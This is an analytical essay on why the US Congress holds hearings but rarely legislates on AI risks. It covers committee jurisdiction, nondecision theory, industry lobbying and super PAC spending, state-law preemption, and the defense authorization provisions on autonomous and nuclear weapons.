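Overlapping jurisdictions probably make hearings more likely and laws less likely. A hearing needs only one willing chair. Suppose five committees can claim a risk and each chair independently has a one in five chance of holding a hearing. The chance of at least one hearing is then about 67 percent. But if a bill needs the consent of three committees, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is one in eight.

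Real committees are not independent, and the obstacle is often smaller than this. A second committee can waive its claim, usually in exchange for a letter confirming that it keeps its jurisdiction, and leaders can take a bill straight to the floor. Still, King notes that bills sent to more than one committee made up a somewhat smaller share of new laws than of bills introduced. This is weak evidence for the veto theory, because bills that touch many subjects may also fail by offending more people.

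Climate policy offers better evidence on hearings. In 2007 House Democrats created the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming, chaired by Ed Markey of Massachusetts. John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, opposed it, and the select committee got no power to send bills to the floor. Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, found that it still held more hearings on climate change and alternative energy over the next two Congresses than any other committee. It also widened the range of people informing the debate by calling different witnesses.

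The select committee could not legislate, so the main climate bill had to go through Energy and Commerce, where Markey also chaired a subcommittee. The House passed the bill 219 to 212 in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Republicans closed the select committee after they won the House in 2010. Lewallen measured hearings and witnesses, not votes, so the study cannot show whether the select committee helped the bill pass the House. It does show that a committee that cannot legislate can still get a subject on the legislative agenda.

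Giving a subject its own committee with full powers does not necessarily remove the overlap either. The House created a homeland security committee after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and made it permanent in 2005, but older committees kept many of their claims to the subject. The 9/11 Commission had counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the new Department of Homeland Security. The new committee added another place to take up homeland security bills but removed few of the older committees' vetoes.

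### Temporary homes for AI

Congressional leaders have tried several times to handle AI outside the standing committees. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, which led to a roadmap in 2024. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the secrecy a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. They lead an AI policy advocacy group and objected at the time, although they supported Schumer's aim of bipartisan legislation. Committee hearings are usually public and leave a record, so outsiders can challenge what witnesses told members.

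In 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, convened a bipartisan House task force on AI, co-chaired by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Congress Should Renew the Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). It could hear experts and write a report, but it could not receive bills. Its report that December called it unreasonable to expect Congress to act immediately and recommended "a flexible sectoral regulatory framework", according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. Under a sectoral approach, existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024), from CRA, an association of computing researchers, also lists moving incrementally among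 the principles.

Those recommendations suited the existing committees, since each would keep the agencies it already oversaw. They offered less to people worried about dangers that belong to no sector. The Center for AI Policy's *How Congress Dropped the Ball on AI Safety* criticizes the 273-page report for using the word "catastrophic" only once, in a footnote. The group campaigned for safety rules, and counting one word is a crude test, because a report can discuss grave dangers as national security matters without using that word. But the count is consistent with the state committee reports, none of which mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own.

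The House did not renew the task force in 2025. That December, Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which would work through 2026 with Lieu as one of its co-chairs. The senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees were ex officio co-chairs, so the two committees with the strongest claims to AI had a say from the start. Because the commission was a minority-party body, it had no subpoena power and could not mark up bills.

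### The proposals for a select committee

Lawmakers returned to the idea of a separate committee in September 2026, after AI company insiders warned that the technology could kill everyone. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee, and Lieu privately pitched one to House Democratic leaders, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Later that month, Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a Senate select committee, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

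Some House members privately objected that a new panel could clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, but Solender's sources thought most members supported the idea. One supporter, the senior Democrat on a standing committee, thought the warnings were wrong but did not want to spend staff time learning about AI when a select committee could do that work. This suggests that chairs might welcome a committee that informs them more readily than one that competes with them.

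Democrats won both chambers in November, and the proposals became part of a contest for Senate majority leader between Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both candidates on November 19 suggesting a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with AI. He said it would complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Senate Democrats were already debating how to put guardrails on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

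Van Hollen replied by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members. Giella (2026) reports in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* that Van Hollen argued AI touches the work of every standing committee in the Senate. Chairs can use the same fact against him, since a joint committee with real power would take some authority from each of them. His plan also promised to strengthen the standing committees' oversight of AI and to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory agency that Congress closed in 1995. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues for a joint committee on the narrower grounds that automating AI research is dangerous.

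Whether any such committee could write bills matters more than its name. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence writes an annual authorization bill, while Markey's select committee on global warming could only hold hearings. In 1946 Congress gave its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy the power to write legislation, and the committee dominated nuclear policy for decades. It also became part of a closed circle of insiders who promoted nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Overlapping jurisdictions slow legislation, but they also make it harder for one committee and its allies to keep that much control over an issue.

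King's research suggests that an AI committee could most easily get power over subjects no other committee has claimed. House and Senate rules strongly protect existing jurisdictions, and most gains come from outside them. Chips, consumer protection and military AI would be hard to take from the committees that hold them, but jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from frontier models is less settled. Chairs have also accepted large losses when they got something in return. The 1946 reform, which cut the number of House committees from 48 to 19, passed partly because leaders promised bigger staffs and seats on better committees to chairs who would lose their posts.

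Schumer took the approach that least threatens committee chairs. His spokesperson told Newsweek that he had spent months working with the incoming Democratic chairs on an AI agenda for January. On November 23, 16 senators publicly supported him for leader, six supported Van Hollen, and about 31 were undecided or had not made their position clear. The contest was still open at the end of the month. In the House, Jeffries, now the Speaker-designate, had not decided in September whether to pursue a select committee. A Democratic majority could create one only after the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, the date given in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

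## Who can keep a risk off the agenda?

Party leaders and committee chairs can keep almost any bill from a vote, and they have used this power on AI. If Hakeem Jeffries decides against a select committee on AI, for example, the House will probably never vote on one, and no record will show how its members would have voted. Companies may also keep risks off the agenda through campaign money, lobbying or merely a reputation for power. The evidence that AI companies have done so is weaker, partly because they disagree with one another about regulation. Some AI risks are probably missing from the agenda even though no one blocked them.

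### Silence in Gary, Indiana

East Chicago and Gary, neighboring steel cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally polluted air, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary did not until 1962. The political scientist Matthew Crenson compared them in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), and *Power* (Lukes, 2021) treats his comparison as a model for studying things that do not happen.

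US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organization, which East Chicago lacked. Crenson thought party machines had little use for clean air because it gave them no specific favors to hand out.

According to Crenson, US Steel kept air pollution from coming up as an issue in Gary for years without entering the debate. Its reputation was enough, because people anticipated how it would react. When activists pressed company executives for a position, the executives agreed that air pollution was terrible and then did nothing. One activist wished there had been a fight, because then the city might have accomplished something.

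Crenson then tested the idea using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Pollution controls also imposed costs on a few companies while benefiting everyone who breathed the air, so opponents had more reason to organize than supporters did.

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined nondecision-making as limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. This keeps a grievance from becoming an issue at all, whereas a legislature that debates a rule and rejects it has made a decision. One of their examples is a small town whose school administrators had serious complaints but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed there and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

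Loss of control is the most plausible nondecision among AI risks. State AI committees, many of which also aimed at economic growth, never named it in their reports. Officials may have avoided the subject without being asked, for fear of discouraging AI companies from investing in their state. This is only a guess about motives, since the reports do not show that anyone held back.

The AI industry also looks more like East Chicago's steel companies than US Steel. It has several powerful firms, and some ask for regulation that others oppose. If Crenson was right, that should make AI risks easier to raise than air pollution was in Gary.

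### What senators took for granted

Bachrach and Baratz thought that shared beliefs could keep an issue off the agenda as effectively as a powerful company could. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for such beliefs in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach listed the witnesses by affiliation and grouped passages into themes.

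| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 |
| Technology industry and also academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no listed industry tie | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

No witness represented a labor union or a civil rights group.

Leach found three assumptions that industry witnesses made and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it are advancing American values against China's. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the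 bottle", and Blumenthal did not expect a pause in development, although some experts had asked for one. Senators who think AI's development is unstoppable have little reason to consider limiting it, so they discuss how people may use it.

This may be a nondecision, but Leach's study cannot establish that. Leach coded the hearings alone, and the method drew on Lukes's ideas about hidden power, so it was likely to pick out assumptions that suit the industry. Leach gives examples of each assumption but does not count how often it came up or was disputed. The paper describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry and counts ten of 16 participants as such, but it lists 21 names, and only eight of those people are affiliated solely with industry.

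Several witnesses with industry ties were critics. Yoshua Bengio, one of them, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had both signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Russell also gave the most extravagant estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion. People can expect huge benefits and still want strict rules. In September 2023, Blumenthal himself and Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers of advanced models. The assumptions did not keep that idea out of the Senate, although Congress did not act on it.

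### Denial, attack and study groups

People who want to keep a risk off the agenda have to act when they cannot rely on silence. In *Cultural Strategies of Agenda Denial* (1997), Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross ranked opponents' tactics roughly by how much effort they take, from ignoring a problem to threatening the people who raise it. Earlier disputes over AI include examples of each.

| Tactic | What opponents do | Example |
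|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Ignore a problem or deny that it exists | An opponent of Idaho's rule on biased pretrial software called it a "solution in search of a problem" |
| Attack | Discredit a proposal or its supporters | White House adviser David Sacks said Colorado's law put "woke" ideology into AI |
| Placation | Offer a study group or a symbolic measure | House leaders set up an AI task force that could not receive bills |
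| Threat | Use money, lawsuits or other penalties | President Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws |

The tactics do not prove a motive. The Idaho opponent may have sincerely thought there was no problem, and legislatures often form study groups because members don't understand a subject. Serving on a study group can also prepare a member who later sponsors a bill, as co-chairing the House task force may have done for Jay Obernolte.

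### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to the disclosure filings reviewed in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The growth comes mainly from the newer companies. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of the year and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

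The companies and their investors spent far more on elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto and AI super PACs spent $250 million on the 2026 midterms. Crypto accounted for $170 million of that, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI. AI developers and a few executives and investors contributed more than $180 million, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending. That total is larger than the super PAC spending and includes gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors.

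*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks that together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors, launched in August 2025. Public First, which says it supports tighter regulation, followed a few months later, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The networks spent $21.3 million of the total supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress in New York, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill.

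Bores lost in June. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push them. A legislator in another state could take the Bores race as a warning without ever hearing from a lobbyist, much as people in Gary anticipated how US Steel would react. Yet Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. By attacking him openly, the super PACs gave their opponents the kind of fight that the activist in Gary had wanted.

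The November results probably weakened the super PACs' threat to lawmakers. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance. The crypto groups' largest loss was in Ohio, where the industry spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Its main super PAC had taken credit for his defeat in 2024.

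Spending totals are also a poor measure of influence. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 policy issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found little relationship between the money on each side and who won. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage because most proposals never get enough attention to succeed. An AI company that wants Congress to do nothing starts with that advantage, so its lobbyists aren't responsible for every bill that dies.

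### Leaders and chairs

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins studied how the majority party controls the House floor. They counted "rolls", cases where most of a party's members vote against a bill and it passes anyway. The majority party was almost never rolled on final passage, while the minority party often was. They concluded that majority leaders keep a bill from coming up when most of their party opposes it, even if it could pass with votes from both parties. Leaders can use this power, called negative agenda power, without an argument or a vote.

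In 2024, House leaders kept the DEFIANCE Act from a vote after the Senate had passed it, and the bill expired. A committee's majority can likewise keep a subject within a bill from coming to a vote. Luz Rivas never offered her amendment on data centers, so the House Science Committee's votes don't show the dispute.

In the Senate, many more people can block a bill, and they can do so because they think it is too weak, as Democrats did with the ratepayer bill.

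House members can force a vote if 218 of them, a majority, sign a discharge petition. These petitions rarely succeed, since signing means defying the leaders who assign committee seats and help raise campaign money. Speaker Mike Johnson had opposed a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but a petition for it reached 218 signatures in November 2025. The House then passed the bill 427 to 1.

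Many members who voted for the bill probably preferred not to vote on it at all, but did not dare to vote no once they had to. Leaders often use their power over the schedule to spare their own members such choices. A lopsided vote after a long delay therefore shows that someone was blocking the bill, but not that members were privately eager to pass it.

The lack of rolls could also have a more innocent explanation. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in "Where's the Party?" (1993) that what looks like party power may just be agreement among party members. On this view, leaders don't schedule strict AI bills because most of their members don't want them, and the bills would fail anyway.

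### The fight over state laws

Crenson also found that issues compete for attention. Where business development was a local concern, people tended to ignore dirty air. Since 2025, the dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws has repeatedly taken up time that members could have spent on specific AI risks.

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill of more than a thousand pages that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law on cloned voices, negotiated a five-year version with him. She then abandoned the deal and moved to strike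 the whole provision.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment on July 1, 2025, during an all-night session. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. Like the Epstein vote, the result exaggerates agreement, because once the moratorium was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. The vote does show that the moratorium had gone further inside a large bill than it could have gone alone.

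Supporters tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the NDAA, but the final text left it out. President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025. Because an executive order cannot by itself override a state law, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous. He also told his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress. The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026, asking Congress to override state AI rules on safety and discrimination.

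The fight also spread to other bills. It is one of the disputes holding up the KIDS Act, and the House Science Committee's June markup left out Obernolte's framework, which combined preemption with safety rules for frontier models.

No one has measured how much attention the preemption debate took from other AI issues, and preemption may have helped some of them. Companies that want one national rule need Congress to legislate, so members can offer preemption in exchange for safety rules. Obernolte and Lori Trahan built their framework on such a trade. Without the prospect of preemption, the companies would have had less reason to accept federal safety rules. But when a bill combines the two, opponents of either can block both.

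Preemption would also leave people with fewer places to take a problem. Many advocates had turned to the states because Congress was slow. A ten-year moratorium on state rules, with no federal rule to replace them, would have closed that route without anyone having to argue that a particular risk was unimportant.

### Can an absence show power?

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who defended the study of actual decisions, objected that outsiders choose which non-events matter. A researcher who cares about loss of control will find its absence from the agenda suspicious, but thousands of other subjects are also missing. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts people would protest when left alone, and they do not, someone may have silenced them or the theory may be wrong about what they wanted.

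Bachrach and Baratz replied that although nobody can see a nondecision, a researcher can observe a latent grievance and the rules and beliefs that keep people from raising it. Lukes requires good reason to think that people would otherwise have acted, and an account of how someone prevented it. The case of Gary met both conditions. People would presumably rather not breathe poisonous air, at least if clean air did not mean losing their jobs, and similar people in a neighboring city had acted 13 years earlier.

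Another critic, Debnam, complained in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) that the concept mixes covert control with a general bias in the system. For AI, the two require different evidence. If a company quietly persuaded a chair to drop a hearing, emails, calendars or staff could reveal it. If senators share a belief that AI is unstoppable, there is no culprit to find, and only a comparison with legislators who lack that belief would show its effect.

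Critics say an AI risk may be missing from the agenda for simpler reasons than blocking. Legislators may have judged it small or thought existing law covered it. Some kinds of evidence would help distinguish these explanations from blocking.

| Evidence | Points to blocking | Points to a judgment that the risk is small or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with members and staff | They wanted to raise the risk but feared the consequences | They considered it and moved on |
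| Strong new evidence of harm | Attention barely changes | Attention rises |
| Similar legislatures where the industry is weaker | They take the risk up | They ignore it too |
| Existing law | Sponsors document a gap and still get no hearing | Agencies or courts already handle such cases |

By these tests, AI risks stay off the agenda for different reasons. Existing law largely explains why Congress did not act on cloned voices in election calls, since regulators used it to punish the consultant behind the fake Biden calls. The neglect of AI welfare and of failures among interacting AI systems can be explained without anyone using power to block them, because few researchers have raised them either. The DEFIANCE Act is the clearest case of blocking, because the Senate had passed it and House leaders withheld a vote, though their reasons are less clear.

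Loss of control is harder to classify. Experts had raised it, so there was an issue to suppress, but nobody has shown who suppressed it. Campaign money cannot be the main reason the risk stayed off the agenda, because state committees had been leaving it out of their reports since 2020, and Leading the Future did not exist until August 2025.

Campaign money could still have kept legislators quiet since then. Retiring members of Congress have no campaign for a super PAC to attack. If fear of AI money matters, then after the attack on Bores they should have become more willing than colleagues seeking reelection to sponsor restrictions on AI companies. Public records of bills and retirements would be enough to test this, although some retiring members may hold back because they hope to work for the companies next.

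## Why does Congress legislate so much on military AI and so little on autonomous weapons?

Defense is the one field where Congress reliably passes AI provisions, because the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) becomes law every year. Most of the 147 AI measures Congress enacted between 2020 and early 2025 were part of an NDAA. But no federal law prohibits the armed forces from building or using autonomous weapons.

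The Pentagon has had its own rule on autonomous weapons since 2012, and Congress has mostly been content to ask for reports on how it works. Few voters have a stake in the subject, and much of the evidence is secret. Interest rose in 2026, when the Pentagon punished the AI company Anthropic for insisting on limits to the military use of its models and the president ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's rule.

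### What the defense laws order

The NDAA for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA*, an Institute for Law & AI commentary (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026). The table sorts examples from that law and the one before it by what they make the government do.

| Kind | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and using | Build computing infrastructure for advanced AI | Give staff isolated environments in which to try AI tools |
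| Testing | Identify AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary got them | Write a common framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models |
| Reporting | Report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed | Tell Congress within 30 days of waiving the review of an autonomous weapon |
| Restricting | Keep people in charge of carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Stop using certain foreign AI products, such as DeepSeek |

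The testing provisions leave most of the substance to the Pentagon. The assessment framework is not due until June 2027, and Congress set no minimum level of performance for models. The required assessments cover only systems that at least 500 people in the department use each year, and they exclude systems still in research. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have few users, so some of the riskiest could fall outside the framework.

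The clearest bans apply to Chinese suppliers. Besides the DeepSeek ban, the fiscal 2026 law bars intelligence agencies from contracting with Chinese military companies that work on biotechnology, including its uses of AI, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Neither ban affects what American companies may build for the U.S. military.

Congress is willing to require some weapons and rule out others. Every year since fiscal 2017 it has forbidden the Air Force to deploy fewer than 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles, and the fiscal 2026 NDAA made this permanent, as FAS's *What’s New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* explains. From 1993 to 2003, an NDAA provision barred research that could lead to production of a new low-yield nuclear weapon. An NDAA could therefore limit autonomous weapons if the armed services committees wanted it to.

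### A rule the Pentagon wrote for itself

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, on November 21, 2012. It covers weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own once someone activates them. FAS noted at the time that the directive was meant to make failures less likely and less harmful, whether they came from coding errors, enemy hacking or human mistakes.

Its central requirement is that a weapon's design leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A person does not have to approve each shot. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy enemy radars in a stretch of desert. If the commander has studied the area and decided when and where to use the drone, that may be enough human judgment, even if the drone chooses which radars to hit.

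A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve it. Before the military uses it in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews for an urgent military need. The directive also exempts some defensive systems from senior review, such as operator-supervised guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

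The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. The revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons programs through the reviews, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to an earlier Breaking Defense report.

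The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons weakens the case for a law. A sponsor has to explain why the directive is not enough, which is hard without knowing how officials apply it. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the directive was designed to ensure safe and lawful development of autonomous weapons, but declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

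Congress responded by asking for information. The fiscal 2024 law requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, the fiscal 2025 law added the annual reports, and the fiscal 2026 law added the notices of waivers. None of these requirements changed what the Pentagon may do, but they may matter later, because a member who learns of repeated waivers would have the evidence that sponsors now lack.

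The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering it to do so within 90 days and to review the directive every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls it a "relatively obscure" document that had become the center of a debate about using AI to drop bombs.

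If the directive had been reducing demand for a law, demand should have risen once the directive looked unstable, and it did. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) attributes the Senate's new interest to growing unease over the administration's changes to Pentagon AI policy. But the dispute with Anthropic began in the same months, so the timing alone can't show that the directive's instability caused the rise.

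### How the nuclear provision became law

The one clear success is a provision on nuclear weapons that began as a bill that did not pass. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, all Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, proposed to bar federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. Lieu also offered it as an amendment to that year's defense bill, again with support from both parties, according to Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*. Senior military leaders said they already followed the principle.

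Markey tried again in July 2024 with an amendment to the next defense bill. It would have made it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on using nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, a routine step that allows a senator to call it up later, though most such amendments are never called up.

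The text that became law came through the armed services committees. Encode, an advocacy group, worked with both committees' offices and led a coalition supporting the provision, according to its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The group has an interest in stressing its own part, but its account fits how the NDAA works, because a provision that committee staff have accepted does not need its own floor time. The committees released the final bill with the provision in it in December 2024, and President Biden signed it that month. A few weeks earlier, he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

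Section 1638 is narrower than Markey's amendment. Under it, AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the section does not require a person in the loop for the steps that inform that decision. Encode notes that it allows AI in early warning, where a false alarm could begin. The section is also weaker than a ban, since it sets no penalty and withholds no money. AGORA lists it under the title "Sense of Congress", a phrase Congress uses for opinions without legal force, although the section also declares a national policy.

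The provision had advantages that a general limit on autonomous weapons lacks. It required the military only to keep doing what it already did, cost no contractor a sale, and dealt with a widely understood danger. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* welcomed it as one of several provisions that support AI safety. Congress could also add a few uncontroversial paragraphs to the annual defense bill, which it had passed 64 years in a row, more easily than it could find time for a separate bill.

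### Few victims at home and few facts in public

In his 1991 article *Reconsidering Policy Design*, the political scientist Peter May described "policies without publics", which deal with subjects that interest specialists but in which no organized group has a direct stake. Earthquake safety was long one such subject. Legislators may face little opposition when they act on these subjects, but they also get little credit, and nobody complains if they do nothing.

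Autonomous weapons come close to being an issue without a public. The people they are most likely to kill by mistake live in other countries and can't vote in American elections. Arms control groups have campaigned against the weapons for more than a decade, but they represent a small public, and companies that sell military drones have far more money at stake than they do. No victim of an autonomous weapon has testified to Congress the way Megan Garcia testified about the chatbot her son used.

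Public interest can get an issue debated even inside a defense bill. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee spent about half an hour debating an amendment to let troops repair their own equipment without waiting for a contractor. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, argued that waiting could lead to service members' deaths, and the committee adopted the amendment by voice vote. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that many amendments on weapons programs, including some with large funding changes, got no debate.

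The committee also votes on amendments in bundles. One bundle from June 2026 has several items on AI, and House Armed Services Committee records show members asking for reports on a proposed defense AI institute and on how the Pentagon gathers its workers' views of AI systems. Requests for reports are easy to bundle because nobody has a reason to oppose them. For the House floor, the Rules Committee set a structured rule, which lets members offer only the amendments that the Rules Committee has approved.

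The Senate Armed Services Committee writes most of its bill in closed session. Closed markups and classified briefings make it hard for outsiders to learn which limits members considered, so they can't easily build support for those limits. Secrecy can also help a proposal, because members can accept the other party's text without a public vote. In June 2026, the committee's Republican majority added a Democratic framework for autonomous weapons to the bill this way.

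Members of the armed services committees often represent military bases or defense plants and work with the Pentagon year after year, which could make them reluctant to restrict it. The House Armed Services Committee's draft on autonomy, in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, calls for "operationally responsive" approvals and "combat-effective" rules on when an operator can override a weapon, and says the Pentagon need not suspend any program while it updates its policy. But the same committees repeatedly overrule the department on missiles, ships and aircraft. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' 2026 bills as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

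The contest with China gives members another reason to hold back. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act* presents the law as an answer to strategic competition with China and Russia. The fiscal 2026 law set up a Pentagon committee on advanced AI whose tasks include judging what adversaries will do with the technology, and when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a briefing on its plans, he suggested a focus on competition with China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

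### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In his January memo, Hegseth also told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of government contracts.

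Anthropic went to court and got a split result. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

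Baumgartner and Jones found that taking a dispute to a new venue can change how people see it. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the courts dealt with procurement law and free speech. Neither ruling decides how much autonomy a weapon should have. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would protect only companies that refuse to work on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could buy from another company.

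The dispute now gave reporters a conflict between a well-known company and the Pentagon to cover, and legislators could take a side without waiting for an accident. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because nobody had been hurt. But it was enough to produce bills, as would be expected if autonomous weapons had stayed off the agenda only because nobody was paying attention.

### The bills that followed

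By early June 2026 several members, mostly Democrats, had introduced bills on military AI. One, S. 4113, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch a nuclear weapon or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, and from using lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and supervision, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The bill also urges the Pentagon to adopt AI aggressively, which suggests its drafters expected to be accused of weakness. The table lists the proposals by sponsor.

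| Proposal | What set it apart | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | A framework for human judgment, testing and intervention | Most of it went into the Senate committee's defense bill |
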